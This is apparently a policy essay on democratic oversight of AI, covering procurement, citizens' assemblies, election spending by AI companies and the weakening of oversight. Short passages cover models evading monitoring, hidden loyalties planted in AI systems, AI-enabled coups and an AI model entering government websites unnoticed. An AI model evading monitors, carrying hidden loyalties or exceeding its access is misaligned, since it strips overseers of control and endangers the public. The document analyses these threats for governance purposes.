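Anthropic gave different reasons for its two restrictions. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that the company considered today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier is well placed to give that warning, just as a manufacturer knows how much weight its crane can lift. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights. That is a political judgement, and Anthropic was not elected to make it for the country.

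A company's limits also protect citizens only while every capable supplier keeps the same ones. By May 2026 the department had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Even so, when the law is unclear, a supplier's refusal may be the only thing that makes a dispute public.

The department argues that its leaders answer to an elected president and that "all lawful uses" lets the law set the limits. But the department makes the first decision about what is lawful, often in secret, and much surveillance law predates modern AI. For example, federal agencies can buy data about Americans' movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it easy to combine such data into a record of someone's life. The department's own policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but a later secretary could change it without asking Congress.

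The legislature should therefore set limits on surveillance and lethal force. Its rules would apply whichever company supplied the model, and voters could remove the members who wrote them. In 2026, a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, recommends putting limits into the yearly defence bill. The House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*). Lau and colleagues report that in November members were still trying to add chip export controls to the bill.

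Passing a limit may not be enough, because the administration has disputed Congress's authority to restrict it. War on the Rocks recommends using the budget to enforce limits. Congress could forbid the department to spend money on banned uses and have GAO auditors with security clearances check that it complies. Agencies would write the detailed operating rules within those limits. Companies would state openly what their models cannot do safely or will not do, and an agency that objected could buy elsewhere. Congress should also make clear in procurement law that openly stated restrictions do not make a company a security risk.

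### Purchasing and staffing rules

A public body can lose its AI supplier through a dispute, a bankruptcy or a government order. The export controls of June 2026 would have cut off any legislature that relied on Anthropic's newest models. An executive branch that can shut down a company's models can, deliberately or not, disable the tools that the legislature uses to investigate that branch.

Low prices make dependence more likely. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. An agency that reorganises its work around such an offer will be in a weak position to negotiate the price once the year ends.

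Caputo recommends that governments sign contracts that let them audit a system and move its work elsewhere, employ staff who can evaluate systems, and use publicly built AI for the most important functions. A contract should let the public body keep its data, instructions, test cases and records in a form that another company's model can use. It should also list the kinds of tasks the model will refuse and require several months' notice before the supplier changes or withdraws the model. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions, and parliaments and regulators should meet at least the same standard.

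An exit plan needs regular testing. Twice a year, staff could give the same set of real tasks to two suppliers' models and do a week's work with the second-choice model. The Congressional Research Service's planned test of five products could be the first such test. For essential work, a legislature or regulator should keep a model with published weights on its own computers. It would probably be weaker than the best commercial model and would need engineers to maintain it, but no supplier could switch it off. A legislature should also sign its own contracts rather than depend on a purchasing office that the executive controls.

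The staffing rule will be the hardest to keep. Suppose 30 analysts answer 60 requests a week, and AI raises this to 90. A government looking for savings could cut the team to 20 and still have 60 requests answered. If the AI supplier then disappeared, the 20 analysts could answer only 40, and fewer still if they had forgotten how to work without AI. The legislature should decide which work must continue without AI, such as urgent advice on bills or responses to serious incidents, and fund enough permanent posts to do it.

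## Involving citizens in decisions about AI

Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. But their opinions deserve no more weight than any other citizen's on how much of that risk the public should accept in return for faster medical research, who should gain when AI replaces workers, or which powers a state should never give a machine, because technical expertise does not settle these questions.

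In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) think the case for a public decision is strongest when a choice burdens outsiders who cannot easily avoid its effects and the stakes justify the expense of consulting people. Their examples include whether AI agents can be legal persons and how safe a model must be before release. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), the UK parliamentary committee wants to ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques, and to settle the details after public consultation.

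Citizens are much less suited to diagnosing an incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests that citizens instead set the limits of emergency action beforehand and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. For example, they could say when officials may withdraw a model that hospitals depend on.

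Voters can give only weak instructions about AI through elections because a single vote has to cover every issue. The November exit poll that found AI and data centres important to most voters did not separate people worried about electricity bills from people worried about rogue agents. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent, but they disagree about what to regulate first and whom to trust with it. A voter who is one among millions also has little reason to study the subject. According to democracy.community, James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, calls this "rational ignorance" and tries to overcome it by giving each person a voice in a small group.

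### Four ways to consult the public

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Often 40 to 150 people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population | Several days of briefings, expert evidence and discussion | Rarely |
| Deliberative poll | Usually a few hundred people from a random sample | Balanced briefings, small-group discussion and answers from experts | Rarely |
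| Online consultation | Anyone who chooses to reply | Usually only what the organiser publishes | No, though some agencies must answer important points |
| Referendum | Every voter who turns out | Whatever campaigns and the press tell them | Often |

An assembly writes its own recommendations, so it is better at producing ideas the organisers had not thought of. In a deliberative poll, people answer the same questions before and after discussion, and organisers can compare them with a control group that did not take part, so the poll is better at measuring changes of opinion.

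### What exercises on AI have produced

In November 2025 two Swiss universities held a citizens' assembly on AI for the country's French-speaking regions. They wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people completed a questionnaire, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Of these, 177 people, about 2.5% of everyone invited, were willing to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 of them. The share with a university-level education was 44% among all respondents, 49% among the volunteers and 37.5% among those picked. The lottery could not correct for interest in AI, which is probably higher among people who volunteer to spend four days on it.

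The assembly's 40 members produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted to limit what AI systems may decide on their own. No Swiss authority had commissioned the assembly, so none had to respond.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI Act. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Even with perfect random sampling, an even split among the 52 Colorado participants would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, but the negotiations went through a working group that the governor had set up and that had no obligation to use the poll. The group included consumer advocates, according to Saunders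 and Furman's *From pause to progress* (2026).

Deliberation changes some opinions. Stanford CDDRL reports that in an earlier controlled poll, people became more supportive of using AI in public decisions after learning about specific uses. At a forum on AI held with Meta, participants' opinions shifted substantially on some questions but did not change on others, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024).

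Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a forum on AI agents in November 2025. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, they were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask before completing an action. The companies welcomed the findings but made no binding promise to follow them.

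Climate assemblies show roughly what it costs to meet in person. Climate Assembly UK had 108 members and a budget of £520,000 in 2020, or about £4,800 per member. At that rate, an assembly of 40 would cost about £190,000. France spent more than €5 million on a climate convention of 150 people that met for longer. Online polls avoid hotels and train fares, but organisers still pay for recruitment and participants' time.

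### The Democracy Levels framework

The Democracy Levels framework, by Ovadya and colleagues, grades how much power an authority, such as a company or regulator, hands over to a democratic process. They illustrate it with rules on how AI may persuade people.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The authority writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Citizens recommend rules, and the authority decides what to do with them |
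| L2 | Citizens' rules take effect unless the authority changes or vetoes them under a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Citizens' rules are binding |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically on a set condition, such as the planned release of a new model |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

The framework separately assesses whether the process deserves that power, for example whether participants are representative, well informed and protected from manipulation. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, which puts it at L4, but it was not designed to represent the public. Meta's forums on AI are meant to be representative but only advise the company, so they are at L1.

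The Swiss assembly reached L1 at most. L2 would have required the government to commission the assembly, promise to adopt its proposals by default and state in advance the grounds for refusing them. The assembly would also have needed a narrower task. A proposal to create a federal AI office leaves open the office's powers and budget, so officials would still make most of the decisions even if they had promised to adopt it.

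L2 is a sensible aim for most questions about AI because elected members can still refuse but have to explain why. L3 would take the final decision away from people whom voters can remove. In the United States, a randomly chosen group that could bind a federal agency would probably also face a constitutional challenge, because *Slaughter* treats an agency's power as the president's.

### What direct votes decided in November 2026

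On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

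Ohio had the most ballot measures on data centres. Trenton banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, with 80% of voters in favour. Voters in Piqua passed a similar ban and removed three city commissioners. In Perry, 87% voted to require developers seeking tax breaks to post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

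These were good subjects for a direct vote because residents know how noise and water shortages would affect them and would have to live with them. The votes also corrected officials who had misjudged local opinion. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half the measures. A campaign group quoted there says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, spending did not decide the results.

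Local votes were less suited to addressing electricity bills, the complaint WVXU heard most. Power prices depend on demand across a whole region, so a town that keeps a data centre out may still pay more if the developer builds it in the next county. Thresholds are also hard to set by ballot. Critics cited in National Law Review say the common 25-megawatt limit is difficult to measure and based on outdated figures for data centre size. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), one Kansas measure bans large water users for ten years unless voters reverse it. Local officials therefore cannot relax the ban if cooling technology improves.

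Voters were deciding about local costs, not the safety of models. If Trenton refuses a developer permission, the developer can train the same model in another state, and people in Trenton will be as exposed to its mistakes as anyone else. The results don't show whether voters support the FRONTIER Act or a pause in AI development, because nobody asked them about either.

Direct votes on how AI behaves raise the different problem of who writes the question. In California, OpenAI and the children's charity Common Sense Media drafted rival ballot measures on chatbots, then merged them in January 2026. The joint version dropped the charity's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). The measure needed 546,651 signatures to reach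 the ballot. State senator Steve Padilla objected that it would amend the constitution and so make later changes too difficult.

Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, proposed two ballot measures to create state watchdogs for AI companies. He withdrew them before collecting signatures, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", which had asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his links to the industry (SFist, *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI*, 2026). In September the governor signed a chatbot safety law that legislators had negotiated with several AI companies (Forlini, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, 2026). Companies influenced that law too, but legislators can amend it next year.

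### Criticisms of citizen deliberation

Small groups can get the public's view wrong by chance. If 55% of a country supports a rule, a random group of 40 will have a majority against it about 20% of the time. With 200 people, this falls to about 7%. An authority can reduce this risk by acting only on proposals that win a large majority, or by putting an assembly's main proposals to a larger deliberative poll. An assembly is still useful when its vote is close, because it shows which arguments persuaded people.

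AI may make larger exercises affordable. Stanford's online platform limits speakers to 45 seconds and prompts quiet participants to talk, so not every group needs a human moderator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere found that participants preferred group statements written by AI to those written by people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks such tools could involve tens of thousands of people without losing minority views. But Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern these tools. A statement that everyone likes may also leave out the hardest disagreement. An assembly on AI should be especially careful about letting a developer's model summarise members' views on developers. The Swiss members avoided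 this problem by deliberating without AI.

Organisers can steer the outcome through the question and the briefing. A control group can show whether the event made participants more supportive of AI, but not whether the briefing was fair. The usual remedy is to have outsiders check the material, as academics and campaign groups did for the forum on agents. Checking the material is not enough, because asking how companies should deploy agents already assumes that they will. Participants should be able to change the question and call their own witnesses. Some evidence suggests that participants do not simply follow the organisers or the loudest speaker. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that support voiced in discussion predicted how a group's opinion would move, and more strongly when speakers gave good reasons.

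Authorities often ignore citizens' advice. In November 2026 about 150 randomly selected people gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, some of which concerned AI. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, but that promise is so vague that the Commission could hardly break it. Elected bodies should be free to reject advice, since voters did not choose the people who gave it, but the law can require them to answer each recommendation by a fixed date. The parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. The council convenes citizens' assemblies, and the parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any.

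AI-generated submissions threaten open consultation more than other ways of involving citizens. In 2017, before modern chatbots, the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI can now make every fake comment different. Officials can respond by weighing arguments instead of counting comments, but many invented personal experiences would still mislead them. Choosing participants at random is a stronger defence, because organisers write to real addresses and meet the people who come. Participants may still ask a chatbot what to think between sessions, so organisers should at least give them time to discuss its answers.

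The same weakness affects the council of 100 randomly selected Americans proposed in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026). The council would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, and developers wanting certain federal contracts would have to adopt one. Members of the public could submit a constitution with 100,000 electronic signatures, but someone might use AI agents to forge them. The Commerce Department's testing centre would also help prepare the council's briefings, so the council would depend on an office that the president controls for its information.

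### Where to attach a citizens' body

A citizens' assembly can report to a parliamentary committee, which can question ministers about the findings and turn the findings into a bill. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, a committee examined its work, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The Irish parliament's AI committee has also asked for an assembly on AI, and repeated the request in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reporting to a committee suits broad questions, such as which powers the state should never give to AI, but the committee's majority can drop the subject if it dislikes the assembly's answer.

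Attaching a citizens' assembly to a regulator's rulemaking gives its members a more precise question, on which the regulator has to make a decision. In June 2026, Britain's medicines regulator published the findings of a call for evidence on its planned rules for AI in healthcare, to which 760 people and institutions had contributed, alongside research that included deliberative sessions with the public (MHRA 2026). But by the time a regulator writes rules, legislators have usually settled the largest value judgements. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would also leave little time to recruit and brief an assembly.

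The scheduled review of an AI law is the best time to ask citizens how much risk to accept. Because the date is set in advance, organisers can start recruiting participants months ahead, and a government cannot avoid the exercise by never calling it. Citizens could consider the same core question at each review to show whether opinion had changed as AI became more capable. They should report to the legislature's AI committee, which would have 90 days to accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

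If AI progress accelerates, a review every two years will come too late. The legislature could therefore keep a pool of perhaps 200 people who have had the basic briefing, replace half of them each year, and call them together within two weeks of AI reaching a signpost.

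## How oversight weakens while the formal rules stay in place

Oversight of AI can stop working without anyone repealing a law. Committees can keep holding hearings and officials can keep signing approvals while having less and less effect on what developers and agencies do. Five processes could cause this. Three have already happened, with AI or with older technology: overseers stop understanding what they see, staff approve a machine's output without checking it, and companies shape the rules that bind them. The other two are predictions. Governments may listen to citizens less once AI does the work that governments needed citizens to do, and a small group might use AI to seize power with little help from others.

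### Overseers who cannot judge what they see

Overseers who cannot follow an agency's reasoning tend to check its procedure instead. A regulator can start treating AI companies the same way, confirming only that each safety report arrived on time and contains the required headings. After a few years, nobody expects it to ask about the substance.

Supervisors can keep their formal powers and still fail to question the figures they are given, as US bank examiners did in 2012. That January, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for measuring the risk of trades run from its London office. The reported risk fell by about half while the traders were adding to their positions. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the trades look safer. Federal examiners worked inside the bank, with the access and legal authority that most AI regulators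 are still asking for. The bank had told them that the new model would sharply lower the risk figure, but they did not ask why. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on the trades.

Using AI may also erode overseers' existing skills. A study published in 2025 followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. Analysts who let a model read bills for them could lose skills in the same way, though evidence from medicine can only suggest this.

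An overseer does not always need to understand how a product works. Medicines regulators approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows, because trials show how patients fare. The same approach can work for AI that reads scans or scores loan applications. But as with licensed verifiers, a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

Research may eventually make AI models easier to inspect. Bullock and colleagues describe two approaches: tracing which parts of a model produce a given output, and reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. They consider tracing immature, especially for large models, and say researchers are still studying how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what the model did. Some models can also evade monitoring. For now, oversight still requires trained examiners, though these methods can help them.

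A regulator can watch for this decline by counting how often its staff find a problem that the company did not point out. Suppose a regulator receives 40 safety reports a year and used to send 10 back with technical questions, but now sends back none. Either the reports have improved or nobody is reading them closely. The regulator can find out which by asking outside experts to plant errors in a few reports and seeing whether its staff catch them.

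### People who approve what the machine proposes

Legislators often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human review. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, can make that review worthless. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people could not do what the policies required. He also argued that the policies let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for harm by pointing to the person who had approved the decision.

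Oversight usually starts to weaken because the system was bought to handle more cases with the same staff, which leaves each reviewer less time per case. The machine is usually right, and a reviewer who disagrees with it may have to write an explanation instead of clicking once to agree. Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) cites Green telling the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

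Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. If the figures are right, the requirement protected almost nobody, even though a doctor reviewed every claim.

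More time would help, but recent experiments suggest it would not be enough. A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system, followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. In another 2025 experiment, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with ChatGPT's help after about 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received advice that contained deliberate errors in some cases, and they scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. This second trial was small, but the doctors had learned that AI makes mistakes.

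People also overrule machines that are right, so a low rate of reversals can mean that the system works well. Without a human reviewer, though, a citizen would have nobody to persuade. Agencies should therefore keep human review but be required to show that it catches errors.

Green proposes something close to this. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, want to "encircle" AI used for public benefits with human oversight, which would make the person who signs each decision one safeguard among several. A small benefits office cannot run an experiment on every tool it buys, so a central technical body could test common forms of human review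 once and publish the results.

The most useful warning sign is the gap between the errors a system makes and the errors reviewers correct. If an audit finds that 5% of a system's decisions are wrong and reviewers overturn 1% of all its decisions, at least four in five errors go uncorrected, even if every reversal is correct.

### Companies that shape the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can begin in the legislature, before a regulator exists. A rule on AI may be worth billions to one company and very little to any single voter, so the company works much harder to influence it. Legislators who need campaign money, or fear attack advertisements, leave out the strictest clauses. Officials who depend on the company for information, or hope to work there, interpret the remaining clauses leniently. The weakened law may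 still look much like the one its supporters wanted.

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on American elections in 2026, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports how much the two main networks raised. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's count of spending up to 20 October.

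| | For lighter, uniform national rules | For stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Best-known backers | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Anthropic, which gave about half the money |
| Raised by the main network | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent by this side on congressional primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
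| Spent by this side on general elections | About $8 million | $6.9 million |

The spending figures add up to $73 million, although CNBC's total is $78.5 million. Together the two networks raised about 34 times what Anthropic and OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). That money may buy more influence, because state campaigns are cheaper and states have passed most American AI laws.

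Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the committees backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz figures aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future says it wants a sensible national framework. Its affiliated nonprofit has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

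The main target of Leading the Future, a network of political committees, was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. One of the network's committees spent $8.3 million against him, while a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary by 35% to 39%. Because the side that spent more lost, the race is weak evidence that money decides elections, but it may still have frightened other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project said the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into not taking risks on AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

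Many voters could not have known that an advertisement had anything to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Leading the Future planned to campaign on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, copying the cryptocurrency industry's approach in 2024. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", the president's movement, and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

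The money was also hard to follow, and voters can punish a candidate for taking a company's side only if they can see the connection between them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the money through federal election records. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises his analysis, reports that the network passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

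The industry's riskier election spending went badly in November. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost although two committees had spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Two Republican candidates for the House, in Montana and North Carolina, lost after receiving more than $500,000 each. Groups that favoured stronger safeguards also had mixed results. But Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Much of the rest helped candidates who were likely to win anyway.

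A donor who backs a safe candidate probably wants access to them after the election. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, expects the spending to pay off "once the new Congress takes office". The defeats in November are therefore good evidence that AI money cannot easily win a close race, but little evidence of how much it influences legislation. Congress's vote on overriding state laws will be a better test. If members who received the money support the override more often than similar members who did not, that will be evidence that the money influenced them, though donors also choose candidates who already agree with them.

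Anthropic's donations deserve the same scrutiny even though they support stricter rules, because a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the version its competitors would find hardest to meet.

Companies can also influence rules without giving anyone money. For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry shapes policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, and nine mentioned control of information. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are a recent example of information control.

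In their 2014 book, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test for regulatory capture than the one people sometimes use, which is whether an industry likes the regulator's decisions. A critic must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry caused the move. Few accusations of capture about AI would pass this test. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors removed protection for dismissed whistleblowers between June and July, and California's legislators shortened the ban on auditors joining their clients. Both changes suit companies, but nobody can tell from the published texts who asked for them. A legislature could fix that by disclosing every meeting that sponsors held with outside groups between drafts.

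### Governments that need their citizens less

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and staff offices, which gives citizens influence beyond their votes. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

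They argue that this leverage disappears if AI does most of the work. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies loses less when its citizens are poor, badly educated or on strike. One with automated surveillance and weapons has less reason to fear that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to propose, draft and explain laws.

A treasury might not notice if income shifted from workers to owners of capital, because total tax revenue could stay the same. Suppose a country taxes all income at 25%, and workers earn 60% of national income while owners earn 40%. The government collects 15% of national income from workers and 10% from owners. If the workers' share falls to 20%, it collects 5% from workers and 20% from owners. Total revenue is still 25% of national income, but the share that comes from owners has risen from two-fifths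 to four-fifths.

The closest evidence comes from "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using two centuries of data, found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and it kept both. Norway's experience suggests that a government should settle who controls AI revenue before it arrives.

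Several obvious remedies could make matters worse. If the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, citizens come to depend on the state while being less useful to it. If it regulates AI-generated culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and believe. A country that restricts AI on its own may fall behind countries that do not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, and concede that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

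Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback in them only makes things worse, whereas people who see a threat usually organise against it. People also act on what they expect, so resistance could begin long before citizens lose their leverage. CNBC's poll gives his argument some support, as 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32% did not. However, Jedlička does not promise a good outcome, because he thinks the fear of very powerful AI could itself cause sudden upheaval.

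Retired people are another difficulty for the theory, because governments court them for their votes even though they do little paid work and no military service. But they live in countries where most other voters still work, so their example cannot show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

Oversight has not yet weakened in this way. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If they are right, opposition will work best while governments still need workers and soldiers, so waiting for proof would be risky. Legislators can track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how many police and military jobs machines have taken over. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

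### Seizing power without many helpers

A leader who tries to take power illegally usually needs thousands of people to cooperate. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out. Soldiers entered the building but did not do so, and within about three hours 190 members had voted to end martial law.

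*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let heads of government, military officers or AI company executives seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The paper identifies three dangers. AI systems that replace these people might obey whoever is in charge, even when an order is illegal. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into a system that others then install throughout the government. A few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or breaking into computer networks. A leader could combine these advantages with emergency powers, which would make the early steps look lawful.

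No one has seized a country this way. AI cannot yet occupy a parliament building, and armed forces still consist mostly of people. Several companies have models of similar strength, so a plotter's opponents would have capable AI too. The danger would be much greater if AI research accelerated and one company or government project moved far ahead of the rest. Competition between developers offers some protection, which is an argument against merging the leading projects, even for safety.

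Elected governments want officials and machines to carry out lawful instructions, and Bullock and colleagues list reliable transmission of democratic decisions among AI's possible benefits. But a system that never refused would have obeyed the order to clear the South Korean parliament in December 2024. The most important safeguard is therefore some capacity for military AI to refuse orders, although the US Defense Department treated a supplier's restrictions as a security risk. A legislature could settle this by listing orders that no public AI system may follow, such as orders to prevent members from voting or to ignore a final court judgment. Outside auditors would also need to check systems for hidden loyalties, and no one should be able to change a system's instructions alone.

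One warning sign would be a highly capable model that only a handful of people can use or alter, with records that nobody outside the group can read. This secrecy sometimes has a legitimate military reason, but legislators with security clearances should still know that the model exists and who controls it.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Most of these processes weaken citizens relative to the state or companies, but AI could also weaken the state itself. Bullock and colleagues use a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor". The state must be strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society must be organised enough to restrain it. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan", while one that becomes too weak to protect anyone's rights is an "absent Leviathan".

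AI could push a country towards despotism by making every small offence visible. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and police rarely punish them. Bullock and colleagues warn that software that catches every such lapse would make many existing laws oppressive, because legislators wrote them expecting officials to use some discretion. But complaints about perfect enforcement might instead persuade legislators to repeal bad laws.

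A country could drift the other way if private groups adopted AI faster than their government. They could use it to create false identities and financial arrangements too complicated for officials to understand, or to produce more activity than anyone could follow.

A state may be strong against a company it has decided to confront but weak against events it cannot detect. In June 2026 the US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn within hours, and in the same month an OpenAI model entered Australian government websites without the government noticing. Measures against one danger can also increase another. A regulator with access to every AI log could find more break-ins, but it could also read a great many private conversations. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that lets officials check a particular fact without seeing the whole dataset. They also recommend that human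 administrators share decisions with AI.

The theory describes the danger better than it locates it, because the right balance differs from country to country and no instrument measures how close a society is to either edge. A legislature can still use the theory to assess each new power by asking whom the power would help if a hostile government inherited it, and who would be unprotected without it.

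### Courts, elections and slow adoption

Sceptics can point to real obstacles to this weakening of oversight. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Defense Department had punished Anthropic unlawfully, although another court upheld a separate order. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed three city commissioners while voting on data centres. The "normal technology" view also predicts slow adoption, which would give institutions time to notice mistakes.

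Courts can be slow to correct errors that involve computers. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, mostly of theft or false accounting, based on records from faulty software called Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the defendants could not inspect the system. A judge found in 2019 that Horizon had been unreliable, and Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024, by which time some of those convicted had died.

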